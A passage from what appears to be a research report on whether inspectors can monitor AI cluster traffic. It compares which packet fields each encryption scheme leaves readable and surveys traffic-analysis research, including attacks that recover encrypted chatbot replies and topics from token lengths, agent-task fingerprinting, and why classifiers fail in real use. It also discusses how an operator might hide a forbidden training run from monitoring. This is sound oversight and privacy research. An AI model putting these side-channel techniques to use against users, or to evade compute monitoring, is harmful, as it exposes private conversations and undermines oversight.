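In transport mode, the original IP header stays at the front. It is followed by a four-byte security parameter index, which the receiver uses to look up the right key, and a four-byte sequence number that counts packets. AES-GCM, the cipher that confidential-computing mode also uses, adds eight more readable bytes, whose value must be different for every packet. The UDP header, the InfiniBand header and the gradient are encrypted, along with a short trailer containing a few bytes of padding, the length of that padding, and a code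 for the kind of packet inside. The packet ends with a 16-byte check value. In total, transport mode adds 36 bytes to the gradient packet, making it 4,194 bytes long.

An inspector with a tap anywhere along the route can see which two machines are communicating. Port number 4791, which identifies RoCEv2, is hidden, so the inspector can't tell from the headers whether the traffic is RoCEv2 or a file backup between the same two machines. The IP header is readable but not authenticated, because routers have to change parts of it on the way.

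Tunnel mode also encrypts the original IP header and puts a new one in front. This adds 56 bytes and brings the packet to 4,214. The new header contains the addresses of the two ends of the tunnel. If those are the communicating servers, the inspector loses nothing compared with transport mode. But companies often run tunnels between gateways at the edge of each site, and a tap between the sites can then read only the gateways' addresses. Traffic from a thousand servers may share one security parameter index and one series of sequence numbers.

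Google decided against IPsec for most of its traffic, for reasons that also affect what a tap can reveal. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh write in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (2022) that Google needed a separate key for every connection, which IPsec does not support. Existing IPsec hardware was designed for a small number of tunnels between sites. It also stores the full state of each connection on the network card, at about 256 bytes in each direction, so ten million connections would need 5 GB, far more memory than a commodity card has available.

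### PSP and its crypt offset

PSP (short for "PSP Security Protocol") is Google's alternative to IPsec. It keeps the original IP header and adds a UDP header whose fixed destination port marks the packet as PSP. A PSP header comes next, followed by the original UDP header, its payload and a check value.

The PSP header is at least 16 bytes long. The diagram in docs.rs' *psp_security 0.3.1*, an independent implementation, shows a code for the kind of packet inside, a 32-bit security parameter index, and a 64-bit value for the cipher. With the extra UDP header and a 16-byte check value, PSP adds 40 bytes, so the gradient packet becomes 4,198 bytes long. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh note that the PSP header is always authenticated, while only a checksum protects the outer UDP header. A checksum detects accidental errors, but anyone who alters the header can recalculate the checksum.

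PSP uses the security parameter index differently from IPsec. The Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* explains that the receiver derives the key from one secret held on the device and information in the packet, including the index, instead of storing a key for each connection. If an operator gives every connection its own key, as Google does, every connection also has its own visible index. Although the port numbers are hidden, an inspector can then sort the packets between two servers into separate connections, at least until the keys change.

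The outer UDP header may hold a second clue. Large networks have several equally good paths between most pairs of machines, and switches usually choose one by hashing the addresses and port numbers. ESP hides the port numbers, so packets between two machines tend to take the same path. PSP avoids this by putting a value in the outer source port to spread the load, according to a presentation at Netdev, a Linux networking conference. If that value stays constant throughout a connection, it also helps an inspector tell connections apart.

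The most important field for an inspector may be the crypt offset, which sets how far into the inner packet encryption begins. Anything before that point is readable but still authenticated. Google's *psp-open-source project* gives the offset in units of four bytes and uses 1, 6 and 11 as examples. An offset of 1 leaves four bytes of the inner packet readable, enough for the two port numbers. The other two are for tunnel mode, where PSP encapsulates an entire IP packet. An offset of 6 covers a 20-byte IPv4 header plus the ports, and 11 covers a 40-byte IPv6 header plus the ports.

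The gradient packet's UDP and InfiniBand headers take up 20 bytes, so an offset of 5 would leave both readable and encrypt the whole gradient. An inspector could then read the queue pair, the type of operation and the packet sequence number. The first packet of a write also has a 16-byte header that gives the length of the entire write, and an offset of 9 would expose it. Later packets lack that header, so the same offset would expose 16 bytes of their payload, or eight gradient values. The offset field has six bits, so the readable part can be at most 252 bytes long.

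Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh call this feature critical for attributing traffic to applications on Google's own network, and say that IPsec can't provide it. IPsec may gain it through a successor to ESP. An early draft of that successor, the IETF's *EESP* (2024), includes a crypt offset so that it can serve the same purpose as PSP. *Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, a later draft by Klassert, Antony and Hopps (2026), describes session identifiers that can depend on the flow inside the encrypted packet. If those identifiers are readable, a tap could separate the flows within a tunnel that now looks like a single stream.

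The table compares the schemes in their usual settings, all applied to the same gradient packet.

| Scheme | Readable and authenticated | Readable, not authenticated | Hidden | Bytes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Hardware addresses, security tag | Final Ethernet checksum | IP, UDP and InfiniBand headers, gradient | 24 or 32 |
| ESP, transport mode | Security parameter index, sequence number | Ethernet and IP headers | UDP and InfiniBand headers, gradient | 36 |
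| ESP, tunnel mode | Security parameter index, sequence number | Ethernet header, new IP header | Original IP, UDP and InfiniBand headers, gradient | 56 |
| PSP, transport mode, offset 0 | PSP header | Ethernet, IP and outer UDP headers | Inner UDP and InfiniBand headers, gradient | 40 |

None of these schemes adds more than 1.4 percent to a packet of this size, so encryption barely changes the total volume of a gradient exchange. Small packets such as acknowledgments grow by a much larger proportion. Because the additions are nearly constant, an inspector who knows the scheme can subtract them and recover the original packet size to within a few bytes, unless the sender deliberately pads the packet. For example, a 10,000-byte write appears as two full packets and a shorter one with 1,808 bytes of gradient, which shows where the write ended. Finding the end of a write is much harder on a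 MACsec link, where packets from many writes may be mixed together with nothing to separate them.

Authentication does little to help an inspector, who can't check it without the key. The sender is also the party most likely to mislead the inspector, and it can write a false value in a header and then authenticate it correctly. Addresses are harder to fake than port numbers because a false destination address would normally send the packet to the wrong machine, although the operator also configures the switches that interpret the addresses.

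### Ultra Ethernet

The schemes described so far were not designed for AI clusters. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* reports that MACsec and IPsec can run at terabit speeds but lack features and scalability that scale-out networks need. Ultra Ethernet, an open standard backed by AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, among others, is meant to replace RoCEv2 on these networks. Its specification (Ultra Ethernet Consortium, 2025) has an optional end-to-end encryption layer that borrows heavily from PSP, IPsec and MACsec.

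An encrypted Ultra Ethernet packet has ordinary IP addresses and usually a UDP header with destination port 4793. These are followed by a security header of 12 or 16 bytes, the encrypted part, and a 16-byte check value, so encryption adds 28 or 32 bytes. As in PSP, the offset at which encryption starts is adjustable. The specification recommends starting right after the security header, but operators can choose otherwise. Rambus, which sells encryption designs for network chips, advertises the option to leave parts of the transport headers readable for inspection and debugging.

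The choice matters because Ultra Ethernet's hidden headers include the JobID, which Hoefler and colleagues describe as a 24-bit field identifying the parallel job that a packet belongs to. On an unencrypted network, an inspector could use it to sort traffic by job without statistical inference, but the recommended setting encrypts it.

The security header includes a readable 24-bit number that may serve as a partial substitute. It identifies the secure domain, a group of endpoints that share a secret. The specification allows one job per domain or several. If an operator gives each job its own domain, the number labels the job, but if all jobs share one domain, an observer learns nothing about them from it. The header also has a 48-bit packet counter. At 24 million packets a second, it would take more than four months to run out of values, compared with three minutes for the visible part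 of MACsec's counter.

Ultra Ethernet also makes individual flows harder to follow because a sender can change a field called the entropy value, which switches use to choose a path, with every packet. In Hoefler and colleagues' 64-endpoint example, machines in different groups are connected by 16 paths. A tap in the middle of that network might record only a sixteenth of an exchange, so an inspector would have to combine records from many taps. The entropy value also replaces the UDP source port, so the usual combination of addresses and ports no longer identifies one flow. The flag that marks a retransmitted packet is encrypted, so an inspector's byte count may include the same data twice.

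The specification's list of attackers' tools includes observing traffic and its timing to learn about higher-level protocols, but it puts side-channel attacks out of scope, whether they use the encrypted data or the readable header. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list only one change to the security layer, a clarification about generating one of the values used in encryption. So as of July 2026, the standard still had no measures to hide packet sizes or timing.

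### Links between sites

Links between data centers are attractive places for taps because they are few and a large training run split across sites has to use them. They run over optical fiber and often carry many users' traffic together. Nokia's *Prospecting for Performance*, a 2025 brief by the analyst firm AvidThink, describes 400ZR optical modules as being rapidly adopted for these links and faster versions as critical for training across distant facilities.

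An operator can run IPsec or PSP over such a link, which leaves the fields described above readable. Encrypting in the optical equipment itself can hide far more. An ordinary Ethernet link fills the gaps between packets with idle symbols, which MACsec leaves unencrypted, so a tap can still separate packets from gaps. Optical transport equipment puts packets and idle symbols together into fixed-length frames and sends the frames back to back at a constant rate. If the equipment encrypts the entire contents of each frame, an inspector with a tap can't tell a full link from an empty one.

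Only the link's capacity remains, and it sets a loose upper limit on how much data could have crossed the link. A 400 Gb/s link can carry 50 GB/s, enough for the full gradient of Llama 3.1 405B about every 16 seconds. An inspector who saw only the encrypted light would get the same record whether the link carried gradients all month or a few emails.

The inspector could ask to move the tap inside the building, to the cable between the router and the optical equipment, where packets are still separate. Some links have no such cable, because modules like 400ZR plug straight into the router. If the module or the router port did the encrypting, the nearest suitable place for a tap would be on the other side of the router, where the inspector would also have to establish which packets entering the router went on to the other site.

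### What AI clusters use in 2026

There is more public information about what equipment supports than about what operators have turned on. Google has given the most definite account. In 2022, Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh wrote that Google used PSP within and between its data centers, IPsec between sites where it had to work with other companies' equipment, and TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, for connections to users. They wrote that doing this encryption in software took about 0.7 percent of Google's processing power, and that PSP hardware saved most of that. They did not discuss AI traffic separately or mention the scale-up links between TPUs.

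Suppliers are preparing for several encryption schemes. A presentation from the chip maker Broadcom (2026) lists MACsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet's security layer among the options for AI networks, in a table Broadcom describes as illustrative. Rambus expects two kinds of network cards: those that run only Ultra Ethernet and need only its own encryption, and those that also run RoCEv2 and need IPsec as well, with MACsec if required. Both companies sell to this market, so their documents are good evidence of what operators will be able to buy but not of what they use.

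For clusters that train frontier models, the best evidence is still nacicankaya's estimate that most ran on unencrypted internal networks in April 2026. That estimate could soon be out of date, because nacicankaya also wrote that full deployment of fast encryption for RDMA (the direct memory access that RoCEv2 provides) would probably have to wait for NVIDIA's Rubin generation at the earliest, and Rubin is now in full production.

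Operators may also combine schemes, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends. If an operator ran PSP inside MACsec, a tap on the cable would show only what MACsec leaves readable. The switches would remove the MACsec layer and could then read the PSP packet's addresses, but the gradient would stay encrypted. An inspector who needed those addresses would again depend on the operator's switches.

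The final table gives what an inspector could observe under each scheme if the sender added no deliberate padding.

| Scheme and place of observation | Endpoints | Flow identity | Packet size | Packet count | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted RoCEv2, from a tap | Both machines | Ports and queue pair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MACsec, from a tap | Only the two ends of the cable | No, unless the 30- or 50-byte option is on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
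| MACsec, from a switch | Both machines | Ports and queue pair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IPsec transport mode, from a tap | Both machines | Only as finely as the operator divides keys | Within a few bytes | Yes | Yes |
| IPsec tunnel between gateways, from a tap between them | Only the gateways | Usually no | Within a few bytes | Yes, for the whole tunnel | Yes |
| PSP, from a tap | Both machines | One index per connection if each has its own key; ports too with an offset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
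| Ultra Ethernet encryption, from a tap | Both machines | Secure domain; job only if each has its own domain | Yes | Yes, but spread over many links | Yes |
| Optical-layer encryption, from a tap on the fiber | Only the two ends of the fiber | No | No | No | No |

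## What do packet sizes and timing reveal about encrypted web and chatbot traffic?

Researchers have published little on recognizing AI workloads from encrypted traffic inside a data center, but they have studied the same problem in web browsing for more than twenty years. Website fingerprinting identifies which web page an encrypted connection carries from its traffic pattern. The attacker is usually someone who can watch a user's connection but can't decrypt or change it, such as an internet provider. An inspector with a passive tap would have much the same access. The method now works on chatbots too, and most of the recent evidence comes from chatbot traffic.

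### How website fingerprinting works

The attacker visits a list of pages many times and records the packets of each visit. The attacker labels each recording, or trace, with the page visited, and software converts it into a sequence of packet sizes, directions and times. The attacker then trains a classifier on most of the traces and tests it on the rest before trying it on a stranger's traffic. The NVBleed experiments on NVLink followed the same steps with programs instead of pages.

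In this invented example, two pages each send a visitor 69,000 bytes. Page A is a short article with one large photograph. Page B is a longer article with three small pictures. In the table, a plus sign marks data from the visitor and a minus sign marks data to the visitor. Each number is the size of a burst, an unbroken run of packets in one direction.

| Trace | Bursts in order (bytes) | Largest burst | Duration |
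|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | +400, −9,000, +300, −60,000 | 60,000 | 0.9 s |
| Page B | +400, −20,000, +300, −15,000, +300, −16,000, +300, −18,000 | 20,000 | 1.4 s |
| Unknown visit | +410, −9,200, +300, −59,500 | 59,500 | 1.3 s |

The total amount of data received can't distinguish the two pages. The unknown visit lasted almost as long as the visit to page B, but its bursts match page A. A classifier trained on fifty recordings of each page would choose A, because it would have learned that the duration depends on how busy the network is and that the largest burst hardly changes.

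Tor, a network of relays that hides which sites a person visits, sends all data in 512-byte cells, so the length of a single packet reveals nothing. But page A's photograph needs about 118 cells in a row, while the largest burst from page B needs about 40. An attacker can estimate these burst sizes by counting consecutive cells sent in the same direction.

Early attacks, such as Andrew Hintz's in 2002, compared the sizes of the files that make up a page. Sirinam and Juarez (2018), in *Deep Fingerprinting*, report that the first test on Tor identified only 3 percent of visits to 775 sites, because it relied on packet lengths. In 2011, another team used better features and reached 55 percent on the same data, and later attacks passed 90 percent. *Deep Fingerprinting* replaced the hand-picked features with a convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used to recognize images. It reached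 98.3 percent on 95 sites, with 1,000 recorded visits to each. All of these accuracies were measured on the web and Tor as they were at the time.

They also come from a closed world, in which the user visits only sites that the attacker has recorded. In an open world, most visits are to other sites. In a test with 20,000 of these other sites, Deep Fingerprinting had a precision of 0.99 (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 0.94 (the share of targets that it found). This test was still easier than attacking real browsing, for example because it assumed that the attacker could separate one visit from everything else on the connection.

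Sirinam and Juarez also tested two defenses that had held earlier attacks below 30 percent accuracy. WTF-PAD adds dummy packets when the connection is quiet, but the new classifier still identified 90 percent of visits. Walkie-Talkie makes different sites produce the same trace, and it held the classifier to 49.7 percent, close to the theoretical maximum. So padding that defeats today's classifiers may not protect a recording that somebody analyzes again in five years, and making two activities look the same is a much stronger defense.

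### Why a streamed reply leaks

A chatbot generates its reply one token at a time, and most services send each token immediately so the user can start reading. TLS encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each message, so the size of an encrypted message reveals the length of the token inside.

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a chatbot's reply to a user's question about a rash, which begins "I need more details about your rash." Subtracting the fixed overhead from the packet sizes gives the lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, where each space counts as part of the word after it. Many sentences fit those lengths. Even "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun missing, can be completed in almost 800,000 ways. The researchers therefore trained a language model to turn lengths into likely sentences. They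 gave it the previous sentence as context, and sample replies from the same chatbot to learn its style. In the rash example, the model produced "some details" instead of "more details", which has the same lengths. Overall, the researchers accurately reconstructed 27 percent of replies and inferred the topic of 53 percent.

The pattern in which a chatbot's tokens arrive can also reveal what a user asked. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. When the text is predictable, more of the drafted tokens pass the check, so more arrive at once. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), researchers have used this pattern to identify users' queries with over 90 percent accuracy.

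When a service sends a whole reply at once instead of streaming it, an eavesdropper can still estimate the number of tokens from the response time, because a model takes roughly the same time over every token. Models tend to break text in less common languages into more tokens. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) combined response times with the lengths of the encrypted request and reply to identify a remote translation model's output language, with an average precision of 76 to 83 percent across three models. The attack assumes that the attacker already knows the user is translating and can watch up to 50 requests.

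### Guessing the topic of a conversation

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one sensitive subject. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models. For background, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no service could answer from a stored copy, and recorded only the sizes of the encrypted messages and the gaps between them. They then trained three kinds of classifier to separate the target topic from the background, and tested them on 20 of the 100 versions that were not used in training.

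The results are reported as a single score that combines precision and recall. A perfect score is 100 percent, and the paper puts random guessing at 50 percent. Classifiers scored above 97 percent on traffic from 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives the threshold as 98, but its table supports 97.) Packet sizes mattered far more than timing for most models. For Mistral's largest model, the best classifier scored 100 percent from sizes alone and 64.3 percent from timing alone. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens in each message, which obscures the lengths of individual tokens, but the score on its traffic was still 83.5 percent.

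McDonald and Bar Or then estimated the attack's accuracy if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they projected 100 percent precision while finding up to a fifth of the target conversations. For eight of those models, they projected the same precision while finding half.

These projections rest on very few observations. For four other models in that group, precision drops from 100 percent to 10.5 percent when recall rises from 20 to 50 percent. A single false alarm among about 2,340 background questions, a fifth of the total, would produce the lower figure. A projected precision of 100 percent therefore means the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of roughly that size, which is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, two in three alarms would be false if the classifier found half the targets. Microsoft's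 *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same work, also warns that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of data.

The two researchers tested three defenses, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini each time.

| Defense | How it works | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
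| Batching | Sends five tokens together | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Sends fake messages at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% |

In simulations, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for the other models, but GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. Padding hides the length of each token but not its timing, and the effect of random padding partly averages out over a long reply. Packet injection keeps replies fast but typically doubles or triples the traffic.

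McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft's Azure by October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never answered. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral chose random padding, which Cloudflare had already adopted in response to Weiss and colleagues. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on Azure, though the score of 92.9 percent was measured with Azure's own padding in place. According to OpenAI's documentation, the padding is on by default, and customers who trust their network can turn it off to save bandwidth.

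### Getting past the defenses

A defense against traffic analysis protects only the link where it is applied. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google host themselves. Many other products relay replies from such a company to their users. The company may pad the messages it sends to the product's server, but the server then removes the padding and often streams the reply to the user one token at a time.

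Sending a few tokens per message doesn't help much either. In one of the team's examples, DeepSeek's programming interface sent an 804-byte packet. Packets with one token were about 266 bytes long, so this one held three. Each token came with 264 bytes of fixed labels, which leaves 12 characters of text across the three tokens. An eavesdropper can thus recover the number of tokens and characters in each successive packet of a reply.

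The team trained classifiers on these sequences to choose among ten medical or ten legal topics. For medical conversations on DeepSeek's own chatbot, token counts alone gave 73.3 percent accuracy, and adding the lengths raised it to 98.2 percent. For GPT-4o's API, the counts were nearly useless, at 11.0 percent, but the lengths gave 73.0 percent.

NetEcho then tries to recover the whole conversation, including the user's question. The attacker first sends the service thousands of similar questions and stores each conversation with its trace. The system finds the stored conversations whose traces are most similar to the victim's. A language model uses them as examples to write a reply whose tokens fit the observed lengths, and a second model generates possible versions of the question. The attacker sends these questions to the real service, compares the new traces with the victim's, and repeats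 this up to three times. The queries cost about $55, and recovering 1,200 conversations took roughly 150 hours of GPU time.

NetEcho's reported success rate is 95 percent, but success meant only that the recovered text was at least 50 percent similar to the original. In the medical test, the questions were so alike that the stored examples already scored 94 percent on one similarity measure before NetEcho reconstructed anything. The improvement in the wording of replies is better evidence. Character-by-character similarity for legal replies from DeepSeek's chatbot rose from 42 to 90 percent.

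An inspector with a packet-level tap on a data center's outside link could therefore learn a lot about the operator's customers without decrypting anything. An operator willing to let an inspector count its bytes would still have good reason to refuse such a tap. Per-minute byte totals would avoid most of the problem because they combine the replies to many users.

### Recognizing what a group of agents is doing

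An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, often using other software as tools. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that these steps leave recognizable patterns in the volume and timing of traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that the earlier paper's system, AgentPrint, achieved an F1 score of 0.866 in identifying which agent had produced a traffic trace.

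In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested several of these problems together. They first sent 60 prompts to ten small open models, 100 times each. A classifier using 168 features of the encrypted traffic identified the model 95.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Burst features alone gave 94.2 percent, while total volume and direction alone gave only 30.2 percent. The length of a reply depends heavily on the question, but the way a server splits it into messages stays much the same. An inspector who accepts a byte count instead of packet records loses most of the information this classifier used.

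The second part is closer to an inspector's problem because it concerns the task rather than the model. Teams of two to five agents worked on tasks from ten categories, such as bargaining, fixing bugs and analyzing contracts. They all used the same small model on the researchers' own server, so differences between models could not reveal the task. The agents talked to one another directly or went through a central planner. The eavesdropper saw only the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model.

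Pouryousef and colleagues then removed every feature based on packet sizes or byte counts. The remaining features described the workflow: when messages were sent, in which direction, in what bursts, and with what pauses. Using only these features, a classifier identified the task with a balanced accuracy of 54.0 percent for teams that communicated directly and 58.7 percent for teams with a planner. Balanced accuracy is the average recall over all categories, so guessing would score 10 percent. With all 247 features, the classifier scored 85.3 and 86.0 percent. The remaining features may still have carried some information about size, since a long message takes more packets and more time. Even so, an operator that padded every packet to the same length would leave much of the workflow visible.

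The test conditions made classification easier. There were ten known categories, and the researchers captured the traffic inside one machine, where no outside network could disturb the timing. The paper gives the number of runs as 2,838 in one place and 3,970 in another. The fingerprint also depended on how the agents were organized. When the researchers trained the classifier on one kind of team and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent.

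### What is different inside a cluster

A web user could visit any of millions of pages, but a cluster that trains or serves large models does only a few kinds of work, often for weeks at a time, so the closed-world assumption is more reasonable for clusters. The inspector could also collect labeled traces by watching approved workloads, as Scher and Thiergart propose. However, the operator would never supply a labeled trace of a disguised training run, which the inspector most needs to recognize. McDonald and Bar Or could produce examples of their target by asking a chatbot about money laundering, but an inspector would need its own large cluster and would have to guess how the operator had set up the forbidden run.

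Cluster traffic is also far more regular than browsing. The training run in Scher and Thiergart's example would repeat its gradient exchange nearly 14,000 times a day. An inspector could average thousands of these repetitions, whereas someone fingerprinting a web visit usually has one noisy trace. Most packets in such an exchange are full, so their individual lengths reveal as little as those of Tor's fixed-size cells. The inspector would get useful information from the bursts, the packet directions and the intervals between exchanges.

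One gradient for Llama 3.1 405B is also more than six million times the size of a 500-token chatbot reply, including the reply's overhead. No inspector could store long packet-by-packet recordings of that much traffic, so classifiers built for such recordings may have to work from summaries. But the volume also makes the traffic harder to disguise. A chatbot company can triple the traffic of a reply with fake packets and hardly notice, while an operator that tripled its gradient traffic would need three times the bandwidth or much more time.

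The most important difference is that a cluster's operator controls the software, and can choose the message sizes, the schedule and how the work is divided. A person browsing through Tor can't redesign the websites, and the companies that padded their chatbots' traffic had to keep replies fast and avoid breaking their customers' programs. The drop from 83 to 52 percent in the agent experiment came from a change in organization that nobody had designed to deceive a classifier. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that a system can't reduce its leakage to zero if it puts efficiency first, but an operator hiding a forbidden training run might have other priorities.

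## Why do traffic classifiers do worse in use than in the laboratory?

In most experiments on web and chatbot traffic, the same researchers recorded both the training traces and the test traces, with the same software and within a short time. A classifier in use has to classify traffic that other people produced later, on equipment its designers didn't choose. Several teams have measured how much accuracy falls as a result. Nearly all their measurements come from internet traffic, but an inspector watching a cluster would face similar problems.

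### One browser, one page at a time

In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014) examined the assumptions behind early attacks on Tor. They trained a classifier on 36 visits to each of 100 popular home pages and measured its accuracy on more visits under the same conditions. Then they changed one condition at a time and tested it again without retraining.

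| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A second page loads half a second after the first | 77.1% | 9.8% |
| The user has an older version of Tor Browser (2.4.7 instead of 3.5.2.1) | 79.6% | 6.5% |
| The user is in New York instead of Leuven, Belgium | 67.0% | 8.8% |

Guessing would be right 1 percent of the time. In the two-page test, the classifier got credit for naming either page.

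Some changes reduced accuracy much less. Between versions 3.5 and 3.5.2.1 of the browser, it fell by only 4 to 13 points. A classifier trained in Singapore lost 8 points in New York, perhaps because both machines were in the same company's data centers and had similar connections. An inspector may not be able to tell in advance how much an operator's next software update will reduce accuracy.

Classifiers struggle with traffic from two pages loaded together partly because they lack suitable training data. In *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015), a classifier trained only on single pages found 14 percent of its targets in a test that included mixed traffic. Adding mixed traffic to the training data raised this to 68 percent. An inspector could similarly record approved jobs running side by side, but even 20 approved jobs would make 190 possible pairs to record.

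A closed world, in which the classifier must assign every visit to a site it was trained on, is harder to fix. Juarez and colleagues took a classifier trained on 100 sites and tested it on 100 web addresses from each of three people's browsing logs. It misidentified 86 to 99 percent of the visits. When the team added a step that rejected low-confidence answers, false positives fell by more than 63 percent.

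Rejecting unfamiliar traffic is a different task from sorting familiar traffic. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, tested classifiers on applications missing from the training data. The usual rule, which rejects answers with low confidence, still accepted 61 percent of this traffic as familiar. A rule based on distance from known examples accepted 34 percent. Rejection improved further when they removed the parts of the training meant to separate known applications. So a classifier that separates approved workloads very well may be poor at detecting a workload that nobody has recorded, which a forbidden training run could easily be.

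### Drift

Web pages change constantly. Juarez and colleagues found that a Valentine's Day drawing on Google's home page split the page's traces into two distinct groups by size. Their classifier's accuracy fell below 50 percent in less than ten days.

Newer methods lose accuracy more slowly. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Single Perspective*, tested 11 of them on traffic from 102 websites, recorded between March 2024 and July 2025. When trained only on data from the first day, the best method identified 69 percent of the later visits and the worst identified 37 percent. When the researchers updated the best method with ten fresh traces per site, it scored 81 percent after nine months and 70 percent after sixteen.

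The passage of time doesn't always make classifiers do worse, though. Sharma and colleagues also used four weeks of traffic from a national research network, where the task was to sort connections into 18 broad categories of service. Training on the earlier traffic and testing on the later traffic did not reduce performance.

Slow drift in traffic patterns may be a smaller problem in a cluster than on the web, because telling training from inference is a broad distinction and gradient exchanges change less often than web pages. Sudden change is probably a bigger problem, because the operator can replace the software on every machine overnight. For example, turning on confidential-computing mode on Blackwell GPUs can raise the NVLink traffic of an unchanged job.

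### Synthetic traffic

Most researchers have studied website fingerprinting with an automated browser that opens a list of pages one after another. In *Online Website Fingerprinting*, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) compared this with browsing by real users. They collected correctly labeled traces by running a Tor exit relay, the last relay in the chain, where the name of the site is visible but the visitor's identity is not.

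Researchers trained one classifier on automated visits and another on genuine traffic, then tested how well each detected visits to any of five chosen sites in a week of genuine traffic containing nearly 1.2 million traces. They measured average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifier trained on automated visits scored 0.03, and the one trained on genuine traffic scored 0.52. A third classifier, trained first on automated visits and then on genuine ones, also scored 0.52, so adding the automated visits did not improve the score.

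The 0.52 score overstates the method's typical performance, because it was the best result among ten randomly chosen sets of five sites. The sixth-best set scored 0.02. In a separate test, Cherubin and colleagues used the classifier to identify which site was visited. Its accuracy was above 95 percent for five popular sites, but below 80 percent for 25 sites and below 60 percent for 100. Of the 100 most popular sites, the classifier missed fewer than a quarter of the visits to 45 sites but more than nine tenths of the visits to six.

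Jansen, Wails and Johnson later released the first dataset of genuine Tor traces in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (2024). When Deng and colleagues tried their 11 methods on it, the best scored 50.3 percent on one measure of precision and 36.3 percent on a stricter one.

An inspector's examples of permitted work could come from real use, but its examples of forbidden training would have to come from its own test cluster. The classifier might then learn to distinguish real traffic from test traffic rather than permitted work from forbidden training. Accuracy might fall less in use than it does for Tor classifiers, because cluster traffic is more regular, but nobody has published a comparison.

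### Leakage between training and test data

A test can also be too easy because its data shares some telltale feature with the training data. Sharma and colleagues demonstrated this with 75 recordings made on a 5G network, each containing the traffic of a single application. Their model sorted connections into six kinds of service, such as video calls and online games. When they divided the connections between training and test data at random, the model's F1 score was 0.992. When they assigned each recording's connections entirely to either the training or the test data, the same model scored 0.567.

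The model received only packet sizes, directions and timing, so hiding the addresses had not solved the problem. It had presumably learned to recognize individual recordings by their quirks. The drop also occurred because several applications had only one or two recordings, so the stricter division sometimes left an application out of the training data entirely.

On the research network's traffic, keeping each day's connections together when dividing the data made no difference. But when Sharma and colleagues tested only on servers that were absent from the training data, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.59. The right way to divide the data depends on how it was collected. They suggest testing how well a very simple model does with a single identifier, which takes seconds. In the 5G data, a model given only the server's address scored 0.999. Researchers should then divide the data so that such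 shortcuts don't help.

An inspector could easily make this mistake in a cluster. Suppose all the recorded training runs came from racks 1 to 20 and all the inference from racks 21 to 40. A classifier could score almost perfectly by learning the racks' addresses, or some small timing difference between the two groups. It would fail once the operator moved a job from one group to the other.

Models that learn from raw packet bytes are especially prone to relying on fields that identify a connection rather than the kind of traffic it carries. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a review of encrypted-traffic classifiers, reports 348 experiments on two pre-trained models, ET-BERT and YaTC, which were retrained each time with different fields hidden. With all fields visible, the models had average accuracies of 0.96 and 0.90 in choosing among ten classes. Without hardware addresses,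 IP addresses and port numbers, they scored 0.51 and 0.62. Part of the remaining accuracy came from fields such as the TCP sequence number, which starts at a random value for each connection and then climbs, so packets from one connection share their leading digits. MACsec's packet numbers and PSP's key indexes could mislead a cluster classifier in the same way.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tested the models on the encrypted data alone. ET-BERT did little better than guessing. YaTC did somewhat better, and it improved when the team replaced the encrypted bytes with a constant, keeping only their length. Good encryption should produce these results, so an inspector should distrust any product that is supposed to find patterns in the encrypted bytes.

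Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found even larger drops in *Shortcut in Generalization*, when they re-evaluated models on connections started by machines that were absent from the training data. On ISCXVPN, a widely used dataset, YaTC's F1 score fell from 78 to 23 percent, and that of another pre-trained model, NetMamba, fell from 73 to 24 percent. These figures are weak evidence about encrypted traffic, because Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that 98.9 percent of the sessions in that dataset were not encrypted.

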